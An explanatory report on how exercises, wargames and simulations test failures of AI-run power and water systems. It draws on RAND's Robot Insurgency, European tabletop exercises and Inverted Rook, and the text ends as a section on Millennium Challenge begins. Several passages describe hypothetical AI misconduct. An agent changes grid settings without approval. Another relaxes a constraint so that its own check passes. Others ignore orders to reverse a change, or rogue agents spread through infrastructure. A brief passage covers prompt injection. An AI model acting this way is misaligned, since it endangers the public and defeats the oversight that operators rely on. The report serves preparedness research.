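# Simulating failures of AI-run infrastructure: exercises, wargames and computer models as a basis for policy

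## What is simulated, and by which methods

AI-run infrastructure means essential services in which an AI system issues operating commands itself, rather than advising a person who issues them. Governments, research institutes and companies simulate failures of these AI systems in power grids, water systems and transport, and base policy advice on the results. The simulations can take place in a meeting room, on a computer or in a mock control room.

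In a hypothetical case from the electricity sector, a utility asks an AI system to investigate a problem on the grid. The system also changes the settings of some equipment without approval. Protective devices respond to the new conditions and cut off part of the network.

The protective devices in such a case are relays, which measure current or voltage and open a circuit breaker when the reading passes a threshold. They have no information about who changed what, or why. Relays and breakers belong to operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. In the example they work as designed and protect the equipment, but customers still lose their supply. If the disconnected lines were carrying a lot of power, that power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip. Engineers call this a cascading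 failure, a sequence in which the loss of one component overloads or disables others.

This can happen even when an AI isn't aiming at a bad result. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes one possible route. An AI agent is software that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with the tools it has. In the example, the agent finds a new configuration of the network that respects every limit, including the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single component. But reaching that configuration takes a series of switching operations, and one of the intermediate states breaks a limit. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a prediction to check, since the few agents that work this way in energy have so far done so on simulators.

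### How much AI controls in late 2026

Whether this could happen at a real utility depends on how much authority the utility has given the AI. An AI that gives advice produces forecasts, warnings or proposals, and a person acts on them. An AI with limited automatic control sends commands without asking, but only within a range that people have set beforehand, such as a band of permitted voltages. An AI that acts independently receives a goal and works out the steps itself. The utility in the example asked only for advice, but the AI had the technical access to act.

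Simple controllers have long switched equipment by fixed rules, but software that learns its behaviour from data is new. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, mapped the uses of such software in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They place predictive models mostly near the equipment, where the models spot anomalies, balance loads and forecast maintenance. They place language models mostly in business offices, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. Because the map includes potential as well as established uses, it does not show how widely AI is used.

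The most detailed account of AI in a working control room comes from Shenzhen, where the local grid company has run a large model called Lingxi since September 2025. According to *First Grid-Dispatch Model for a Megacity Completes a Year in Shenzhen* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), the dispatchers of the city's distribution grid receive 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters these signals, which has cut the number each dispatcher monitors from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. It also checks switching orders in ten-odd seconds, a task that took a dispatcher about half an hour. Both functions are considered advisory, but the filtering also limits what dispatchers can act on, because they don't see the alarms it removes.

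Since the start of 2026, Lingxi has also played a part in the grid's self-healing, the automatic rerouting of supply around a fault. When automatic restoration succeeds, 10-kilovolt equipment regains power in 1.5 minutes on average. This role moves Lingxi from advice towards automatic control, but it is hard to say how far, because the newspaper calls the model the dispatcher's assistant and does not specify which switching commands, if any, it issues itself.

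Announcements in this field can make an AI's role sound larger than it is. In July 2026 a hydropower company in Sichuan launched a model for its 10-gigawatt complex of dams, wind farms and solar plants. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that the model handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. But *Summer Peak Brings an "AI Dispatcher"* (Economic Information Daily, 2026), published at the launch, reports that people in the industry expect to keep to "AI assists, people decide" for a considerable time, with staff responsible for key dispatch decisions. The time saving the company reports is also in planning, where analysing river inflows and drawing up an operating plan now takes about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours.

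Automatic control within fixed limits is easier to find on the consumer side of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have recently started to come online. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and the other shifts consumption to cheaper hours. China pools car chargers, batteries and similar loads into "virtual power plants", which a grid operator can call on much as it calls on a generator. Xinhua gives their maximum adjustable capacity as 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, but nobody has published how much of that AI controls. A supervisor at a charging station in Chengdu told Xinhua that once the cars join such a pool, AI will schedule their charging and discharging within the range and battery level that their owners set.

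Public evidence suggests that American utilities use AI mainly for monitoring and planning. RAND notes that grid operators use it to monitor lines and isolate faults. Duke Energy uses AI agents in studies of new grid connections, and one of its managers says in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* that engineers make all the final decisions. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it. There is less public evidence about water and gas utilities. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's regulator ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days.

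Independent action by AI remains mostly a research subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that agentic systems were still rare in energy. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, lists agentic workflows as only emerging. According to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, EPRI also won a US Department of Energy grant, announced in July 2026, for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" in local distribution networks. A Chinese research team, whose work Zhu (2026) describes in *New Study Proposes a Grid-Dispatch Framework for Large-Model Agents*, wants to bring agents into control rooms in three stages. Agents would begin as a "smart patch" for tasks that overload dispatchers, and humans would still supervise them in the last stage. None of these sources shows an AI in sole charge of a whole grid. Most simulated failures of independent AI therefore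 concern systems that utilities may install later.

### Malfunction, attack and loss of control

Malfunction is one possible cause of an unapproved change of settings. A language model can fabricate a plausible but false reading and act on it. A predictive model can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. Nobody intends harm in either case, and the system stops when someone shuts it down.

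A person may also cause the failure by misusing or attacking the AI. An agent that reads maintenance notes and emails can mistake a sentence in them for an instruction. An attacker can plant such a sentence deliberately, which is known as prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues remark that this turns a security problem into a question of where an order came from.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The unapproved change of settings would become a loss of control if the dispatchers told the AI to reverse it and the AI carried on, or if the AI had gained access that they did not know how to revoke. Loss of control differs from a malfunction in whether people can stop the system, regardless of the damage, since a malfunction can black out a city and a loss of control may break nothing for weeks.

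In the first minutes, the dispatchers see the same screen in all three cases, but each case requires a different response. After a malfunction, returning to an earlier version of the software may be enough. After an attack, other systems with the same access are also suspect. If people have lost control of the AI, any remedy that relies on its cooperation is useless. Exercise organisers therefore look for no-regret measures, which are worth taking whichever explanation of a crisis, or whichever future, turns out to be true. Keeping staff who can run the grid without the AI is a plausible candidate.

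All of this concerns an AI that operates infrastructure. Officials learn little about a faulty operator from an exercise about an AI that attacks from outside. If they rehearse a hostile AI breaking into a utility's network, they succeed by keeping it out or removing it, and the utility loses nothing it needs. An AI that errs while operating the grid has valid credentials, so a search for intruders finds nothing. Ordinary checks can also miss its errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent facing a problem with no feasible solution may relax one of the constraints, and the check then compares its plan with the relaxed version and reports no violation. Removing the AI also leaves its work undone. Officials who have practised only against an intruder have not practised noticing the fault, deciding to withdraw a system that customers depend on, or managing without it.

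Some lessons carry over, because restoring supply, deciding which hospitals come first and informing the public are much the same tasks whatever caused the blackout. Some incidents could also combine an attack with an AI failure. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) discuss cyber-defence systems that choose and carry out responses in control networks without waiting for a person, though most current ones remain bound by predefined rules and human oversight. Such a system might disconnect healthy equipment during a real attack, and the utility would then have to deal with both problems at once.

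### Taking control back

Most exercises and studies in this field eventually address whether people can take back control. An override is any means by which a person or an independent device stops, replaces or limits an automated controller's commands. For example, a driver can switch off cruise control by touching the brake. Manual fallback means running a service by hand, or with simpler equipment, after automated control is lost, as when a police officer directs cars because the traffic lights have failed. A targeted shutdown switches off selected systems that are suspect or vulnerable and leaves the others running, like turning off the kitchen circuit at the fuse box while keeping the upstairs lights on.

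The everyday examples make the method look slightly better than it is, because a driver can see the road, while a dispatcher may learn of a wrong command only from its effects. CISA and its partners warn that where an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise utilities to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. In the first hour of a crisis, a targeted shutdown may be impossible because nobody yet knows which systems are suspect.

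Zhang and colleagues propose an "unplug-the-agent" drill, in which a utility withdraws the AI at regular intervals and measures whether the staff on duty can take over manually within the original time scale. They reason that staff gradually lose this skill during long periods of uneventful operation, and that the loss would not show up in the agent's own performance figures.

A safeguard also has to be independent of the system it protects. If an AI controller and the alarm that monitors it both rely on the same faulty sensor, the controller errs and the alarm stays silent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables both a system and its safeguard.

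### Four methods

Organisers can study such events in advance in four ways. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants decide how to respond to a scripted crisis but do not operate any equipment. In a wargame, human or machine players make moves, usually against opponents, and those moves change what happens next. A computer simulation is a mathematical model of a physical system that analysts run many times under different conditions. A simulator study is an experiment in which real operators work on a simulated plant, vehicle or control room while researchers measure their responses.

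| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A script and people who hold, or play, the responsible posts | Decisions, disagreements, gaps in authority | Who may order the AI's disconnection, and do the others agree? |
| Wargame | Players with opposing aims, rules, a way to settle results | A chain of moves and countermoves | How might an opponent exploit a utility's reliance on AI? |
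| Computer simulation | Equations or rules for the grid and its controllers, a range of conditions | A spread of outcomes over many runs | Under which conditions does a local fault become a cascade? |
| Simulator study | Trained operators, a replica of their workplace, a staged fault | Reaction times, errors, successful and failed takeovers | How long do dispatchers need to notice a wrong command and correct it? |

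War gaming is the oldest of these methods. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, published rules for a game played on maps, in which two sides gave orders and an umpire decided the results using tables and dice. The Prussian army adopted it for training. In the 1950s analysts at RAND, the American research institute, adapted gaming to political crises, with teams playing the role of governments. Herman Kahn and others there wrote scenarios of nuclear war, for which there was almost no experience to draw on.

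In a tabletop exercise, such as RAND's Robot Insurgency, the organisers steer the discussion with injects, pieces of scripted information that they give participants as the crisis unfolds. One inject might be "The operator reports that the AI has reversed your instruction." Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what they conclude. Participants can decide to disconnect an AI without anyone checking that the switch exists, so the result is evidence about what officials would try to do.

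A wargame adds consequences, so it depends on adjudication, the procedure for deciding what a player's move achieves. If a team cuts the AI's network connection, an umpire or a rulebook must determine whether that works. The same players can draw opposite lessons depending on how strict the umpire is.

In a computer simulation, the model's assumptions determine the outcome instead of an umpire. Researchers at RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of grid operators with AI. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. A discussion could not have produced that finding, but it holds only as far as real operators behave like the modelled ones. The number of runs also matters. POWER Magazine quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory as saying that the plausible futures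 of the American grid can run into the billions, and that operators today analyse only a few.

Simulator studies measure how real operators perform, which the other methods have to assume. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, plan to test AI tools for grid operators on different scenarios at its Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center. Such a trial is a simulator study only if researchers also measure how operators perform with the tool, including when the tool is wrong.

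### Four purposes

The same method can serve different purposes, and the standard of success depends on the purpose. Suppose a utility stages the case of the unapproved change to explore the problem. The exercise succeeds if a participant discovers, for example, that the contract with the AI's supplier does not state who may switch the system off. For this purpose, the scenario need not be likely, or even very realistic. If the purpose is training, the exercise succeeds if the dispatchers handle the case better afterwards.

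Testing a plan takes more preparation. The utility needs a written plan containing a claim that a test could disprove, such as "the night shift can take over within ten minutes". Failing the test is strong evidence against the plan, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because the staff may have known that a drill was coming or the organisers may have chosen an easy fault.

Prediction demands the most of a simulation. To predict that such an event would black out a given number of homes, or that a certain override would halve the damage, an analyst needs a simulation with predictive validity, the degree to which simulated results match what happens in reality. The only way to establish this is to compare simulated events with real ones, and there are hardly any real events involving AI agents in charge of a grid. Years of smooth operation would not provide the missing evidence either. Zhang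 and colleagues observe that an AI earns autonomy by performing well under normal conditions but has to justify it under rare ones, and they would grant more autonomy only on evidence from the rare conditions. For now, most of that evidence has to come from simulations, so somebody must still decide how far to trust them.

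## Tabletop exercises: officials facing a failure of AI-run systems

Each of RAND's tabletop exercises for AI crises needs a script, a room and two hours, so RAND can repeat them often. Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year. The runs total more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per two-hour run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

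### The Day After method

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s for a US Air Force study of how Washington might deal with the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) explain in *"The Day After..." Study* why they chose exercises over other methods. A literature review would have covered only the views of people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more exact than they were. The team also rejected a game between two opposing sides, because each game might have unfolded too differently for them to compare the players' strategies.

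Groups of 6 to 12 people advised a fictional president in three steps. On "the day of", a crisis changed the nuclear status quo. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The group then went back months or years, to "the day before", and discussed which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president. In all, 239 people took part in at least one exercise. Millot and colleagues had picked them deliberately and claimed no statistical relevance for the results, but believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

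*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version, which fits two turns of a crisis into one short meeting. RAND looks for 10 to 16 players with relevant careers and knowledge, and doesn't ask them to prepare. For the exercise described below, it started with officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, and followed up recommendations from invitees and its own experts. This method finds well-informed people quickly, but it probably favours those who already take AI crises seriously.

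The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the president. Each player represents one post on the committee but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today.

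In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and consequences. The group starts from courses of action that the organisers wrote and attributed to the players' fictional staffs.

The second turn opens with another briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened, and the group discusses its options again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", or reason backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. In 1993 this step was called the "day before" and every group did it, but it is now optional.

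A notetaker records the discussion, including needs that players imply but don't state. RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and produce an after-action report by sorting them under three headings: the issues on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they found they lacked.

Such a report includes the analysts' own inferences as well as what the players said. In the exercise on rogue AI agents, for example, players asked whether they could shut down the riskiest machines and leave the others running. Smith and colleagues infer that the government needs to know which machines are in use and have a way to work with the companies concerned, and that it may also need shutdown switches and manual backups. The exercise provides evidence that officials and analysts ask this question in a crisis, but the list of needs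 depends on what Smith and colleagues think would answer it.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months from spring 2025 and published the after-action report that October. The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A large cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The government doesn't know who is responsible. It is considering military action against the countries it suspects and a shutdown of digital systems.

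When the group reconvenes, a week has passed in the game. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their motives, and they do not communicate.

Robot Insurgency is therefore mainly about an AI that attacks infrastructure from outside. The agents seize water and power controls that no utility has handed over to them. Driverless vehicles are a partial exception, because an AI runs them legitimately until the attack, and switching them off withdraws a service that people use.

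Fifty people played, according to the participant table that Smith and colleagues provide (the totals are sums of their figures):

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
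| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues report that players "in all exercises" wanted something, they are including both runs. Such findings are useful for listing ideas but are weaker evidence of how a real Principals Committee would decide.

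The players included no infrastructure operators, who could have explained what happens in a pumping station when someone disconnects its controller. RAND invited current officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The list does not include the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security, and no category of player is for people who run power or water systems.

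#### Who did it

Players in every run tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States would find it hard to get China's help while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

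The script partly explains this result. The organisers withheld the culprit's identity and made the uncertainty one of the decisions for the first turn, so players could be expected to discuss it. But the players themselves noticed that the best responses are mutually exclusive, which is a good argument for investing in faster attribution, as several of them suggested. The argument is weaker for a utility whose own AI has failed, because its dispatchers have to decide whether to suspect the AI, an intruder or a faulty sensor, and that decision does not involve foreign policy.

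Players also looked for no-regret measures, and named stronger cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolation fits the "no-regret" label less well than the defences do. Cutting off a suspect data centre may be sensible whoever the attacker is, but it would be a mistake if the data centre had not been compromised and hospitals relied on it. The players seem to have been aware of this problem, since they asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect society and the economy.

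Players in all four runs also worried about the next attack. They said that uncertainty about it would push them towards more aggressive responses, including preventive steps that would themselves disrupt services. Similarly, after an AI failure on the grid, officials who can't rule out a second failure may shut down more than the first one warrants.

#### What to switch off

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They questioned whether a wide shutdown was feasible and asked about a targeted one, but did not know which systems were most vulnerable. For an initial list, they fell back on the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines. These are whole branches of the economy, such as energy or water, so an official can't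 use a list of them to decide which plant to disconnect first.

Any shutdown would also require cooperation at short notice from the companies, some of them abroad, that build, sell and operate the machines. Some players suggested building shutdown switches physically into the machines, since a command sent through compromised software may have no effect. Two of the groups looked back at how the country could have introduced such switches in time and raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker would also want a switch that can stop every vehicle of one make.

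Smith and colleagues do not clearly distinguish between "unplugging" infrastructure, taking it offline and shutting it down. If staff at a water utility disconnect a treatment plant from outside networks, its local controllers may be able to keep the pumps running. If they also switch off the controllers, the water stops unless someone can operate the pumps by hand. Disconnection is often enough against an intruder, but not when the faulty AI is itself the controller.

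Doubts about shutting down infrastructure predate AI agents. Between January and June 1995, RAND ran a Day After exercise for the Pentagon six times, using a scenario in which a conflict with Iran included attacks on American information systems. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports a broad consensus that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. Some players also doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. They were more attracted to a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures and incentives that would keep the country functioning under attack.

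Thirty years later, players who faced software that spreads by itself did want a shutdown, but they were no more confident that the government could carry it out. This doubt is worth investigating because two different groups had it, but it is not evidence that a shutdown would fail, since neither group tried to switch anything off.

#### After the agents had spread

In the second turn, players in every run thought that the agents had probably compromised much of the critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, players pointed out that their plans required constant contact with companies and allies, and that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so they wanted trusted communications in place before a crisis. In the body of their report, Smith and colleagues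 attribute this point to that one run, but in the summary they attribute the wish for secure communications to "many participants", which may make the idea seem more widespread than it was.

Every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and so could also damage the infrastructure the players were trying to save. With an engineer or a rulebook, the players would have seen this problem at once, but a brainstorming session can leave both ideas on the same list.

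Much of the remaining discussion was about foreign states and the American public. All groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis with a rogue AI, and worried that hostile states would exploit the confusion. Two groups discussed the public and could not agree on its role. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

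### What the design leaves untested

In Robot Insurgency, nobody adjudicates the players' decisions, and the organisers wrote the second turn in advance. If one group orders every suspect machine off within an hour and another waits for better intelligence, both still learn a week later in the game that the agents have spread around the world. The exercise therefore can't show whether an early shutdown would have contained them.

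The most pessimistic finding, that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, also depends on the scenario. Smith and colleagues attribute it to how far the agents had spread in the exercise. The organisers chose to emphasise loss of control because the potential damage is so large, while acknowledging that nobody knows how it would happen. The players' pessimism was a reasonable reaction to the scenario, but the exercise provides no evidence on whether a real rogue AI would spread as far.

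RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. Smith and colleagues say the changes were meant to sharpen the discussion, but don't specify them. Revising an exercise between runs makes sense when the aim is to find good questions, and the 1995 exercise evolved in the same way. But it makes agreement between runs weaker evidence. If an early group asks for a targeted shutdown and the organisers then add that option, a later group that favours it has not come up with the idea independently. The 1993 researchers had rejected two-sided games because they wanted to compare their groups.

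The exercise is much better at raising questions that officials can check afterwards than at predicting how officials would behave. When players ask which systems to disconnect first and nobody knows of a list, an official can find out the next day whether one exists. Officials can also check whether a delivery robot has a switch, whether its manufacturer has an emergency contact and whether there is a secure line to an ally. A single run is enough to raise such a question, and it doesn't matter whether a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst thought of it. Claims about how officials would behave are harder to support because they depend on who played and what the organisers presented to them. Girven describes the purpose of the series as preparedness rather than prediction, which fits these strengths.

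Smith and colleagues want to run the scenario again and give players some of what they wished for, perhaps quick attribution of the attack or better protected infrastructure. If RAND kept the rest of the script fixed, it could compare the new runs with the earlier ones to see whether fast attribution changes decisions as much as players expect. The comparison would still not show whether those decisions restore the water supply.

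### European officials and a misused model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

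The crisis centres on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a company that the government has publicly backed and funded. Criminals use the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government can still put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download this model and run it on their own machines, so pressure on a single company no longer helps.

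American players had asked who was responsible, while the Europeans spent much of their time on whether they were in a crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed thresholds, officials debated the situation instead of responding to it. The difference probably comes from the scripts, since 26 deaths in one city leave little doubt, while a rising number of criminal attacks has no obvious point at which it becomes a national emergency. A failing AI in a control room could easily look more like the European case. If a predictive model drifts, its first bad commands may look like ordinary faults, and a utility that has not decided beforehand how many faults are too many may wait too long to stop using the model.

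The officials also found it hard to act against a company their own government had promoted, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. A utility that has built its operations around one supplier's AI could face the same problems. Of the remedies raised in the exercises, public funding and procurement seem the most useful here, because a buyer can demand information as a condition of the contract, before anything goes wrong.

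The European officials could not decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. This is much the same gap as the missing list in Robot Insurgency. The European and American exercises had different countries, players and scripts, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among four runs of one script. The findings are not fully independent, though, because RAND designed both exercises and both presented officials with threats to infrastructure.

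Participants proposed protective measures ranging from restricting access to the AI model to staging simulated attacks on critical systems. They found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

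FlowGPT is a tool that criminals use. It does not run any infrastructure, so the officials never had to replace it with people.

### Inverted Rook and the problem of duration

RAND's *A New Wargame for a New Kind of Crisis* (2026), a video with two of its researchers, describes Inverted Rook, a RAND game about attacks on American infrastructure during a war abroad. The game brings together national security leaders, emergency managers and private infrastructure operators. In the researchers' example, China moves to invade Taiwan and the United States intervenes. Hackers then target American banks, shipping at the ports is disrupted and the electric grid comes under attack. The attacker is a state, and AI plays no part in the example.

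The game is part of a longer line of work. RAND's *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2024) discusses threats to seven classes of infrastructure and works through a hypothetical campaign against them. RAND's *Preparing the Homeland for Great-Power Conflict* (2026) describes a related 2025 game, West Rook, which tested how state and local officials in California and their federal partners set priorities under stress.

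For AI-run infrastructure, the most important lesson from Inverted Rook is that a long disaster could break current response systems. According to RAND, these systems are built for short disasters, and in a long one states begin to hold back resources for themselves. Robot Insurgency skips the week between its two turns, so its players never have to staff it. Manual fallback in a real utility requires crews, who get tired. If several utilities had to withdraw the same AI product on the same day, each would need all its own staff and could not lend any to its neighbours, so their usual backup would also have a common-cause failure. Inverted Rook did not examine this case, but its lesson about hoarding suggests that this could happen.

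Inverted Rook also exposed a conflict over authority. In an ordinary disaster, local and state agencies respond first and the federal government backs them up. When many systems fail at once, officials may not know whether the failures are connected, and the federal government loses time if it waits to be asked. RAND's researchers therefore want to clarify in advance when it may act. Public messages may also conflict, because leaders in Washington may want to project strength to deter the enemy while local officials urge caution so that residents stay prepared.

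The same tension could arise after an AI failure, even if no enemy caused it. A company or ministry that wants to preserve confidence in the technology has a reason to play the problem down, while a water utility needs its customers to fill their bathtubs in case the supply stops.

### What AI companies rehearse

The companies that build advanced AI hold their own exercises but publish very little about them. The main account is *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published in Axios on 9 October. Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, which they think would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. The "day after" in the headline does not seem to refer to RAND's method, which Curi does not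 mention.

This planning starts from an infrastructure failure but is mainly about the political reaction. Although the companies examine worst cases, they concentrate on educating members of Congress. They see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly. They expect this to be difficult because the economy depends on investment in AI and many open-weight models are already available.

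OpenAI confirmed to Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's other sources on the planning are unnamed. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but others in the security business are less alarmed. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls it "far-fetched" that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had warned in September.

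RAND's after-action reports describe who played and the assumptions in the script. Curi's article gives no number of players, format or results for the companies' exercises, so it is evidence of what worries executives but not of how well prepared they are. This lack of detail is a practical problem for governments, because many players in Robot Insurgency expected to need the companies' help, given that most AI expertise is in the private sector. Apart from joint events such as an exercise that CISA held with companies in 2024, officials and companies seem to rehearse their parts in such a crisis separately.

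Curi also mentions a proposal in Congress to require a kill switch on advanced AI. The proposal has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A company whose model runs part of a water or power system would have to withdraw only that model, but the utility's staff may not be ready to take over. Curi gives no indication that any company has practised this.

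## Wargames with opposing sides, autonomous machines and language models

RAND wrote the second turn of Robot Insurgency in advance. In a wargame, the second turn depends on what both sides did in the first, so opponents can look for weak points in a plan and exploit any delay.

### One turn

In a hypothetical wargame, an AI system that runs the power grid in one region has started to send wrong commands. One team plays the grid operator, and another plays a hostile state that didn't cause the fault but wants to exploit it.

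Each team writes its orders without seeing the other's. The operator orders its staff to cut the region off from the rest of the grid to stop the trouble spreading. The hostile state orders its hackers to disable the mobile network that the repair crews use. The umpires then decide the combined effect of both orders. They might rule that the region is isolated, that a third of its demand is unmet and that the operator can't reach its crews. They tell each team the parts it could plausibly know, and the next turn starts from there.

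The operator now has to restore supply without a working phone network. The main advantage of a wargame over a tabletop exercise is that it produces such combinations of problems without anyone having to script them. But the new situation is only as credible as the umpires' ruling about the region, which they could have reached in several ways.

### Three ways to settle the same move

Expert umpires rule from experience. An engineer who knows the region might say that it imports a third of its power and will lose supply within seconds if the transmission lines disconnect. Another might remember a storm in which local power stations kept most homes supplied, and rule that the region would cope. Experts can deal with moves that the rules don't cover, but the players can't know beforehand which expert's experience will decide the result.

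Fixed rules replace the expert's opinion with odds. For example, an isolated region might keep its supply if the player rolls 8 or more with two dice. That happens in 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or 42% of the time. A bonus of one point for well-trained crews raises the chance to 58%. The players know the odds before they choose, and the umpire can't favour a side. But two groups that make the same move may get opposite results, and the threshold of 8 is itself someone's choice.

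A computer model calculates the result from quantities such as supply and demand. If the region uses 900 megawatts and its own power stations produce 600, relays must disconnect a third of the demand, and the rest keeps its supply if they act fast enough. At night, when demand is perhaps 550 megawatts, nobody loses power. The model treats every group alike, but its programmers may have left things out, such as the faulty AI itself, which may still be running the power stations inside the isolated region.

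An experienced dispatcher would probably raise that problem at once, which is a reason to combine the methods. For moves such as cyberattacks and information campaigns, RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames* recommends combining test data, historical data, modelling, and research on psychology and group dynamics. An infrastructure game needs a similar mixture, because the effect of a blackout depends on how people react as well as on the flow of power.

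Whatever the method, players need to know the rules before they decide. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), a preprint on what wargames can teach, argues that without rules fixed in advance, the results depend on chance or the umpires' whims, and players have no reason to make the best decisions they can. Umpires may change the rules between turns if they announce the change. One reason the preprint gives for using dice is that they discourage players from winning by exploiting the rulebook.

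### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge, a game that the US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002 to test its ideas about future warfare. It involved 13,500 service members and cost $250 million. It linked real troops with 50 models and simulation systems (Garamone, 2002, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*). Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs the events from the after-action report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

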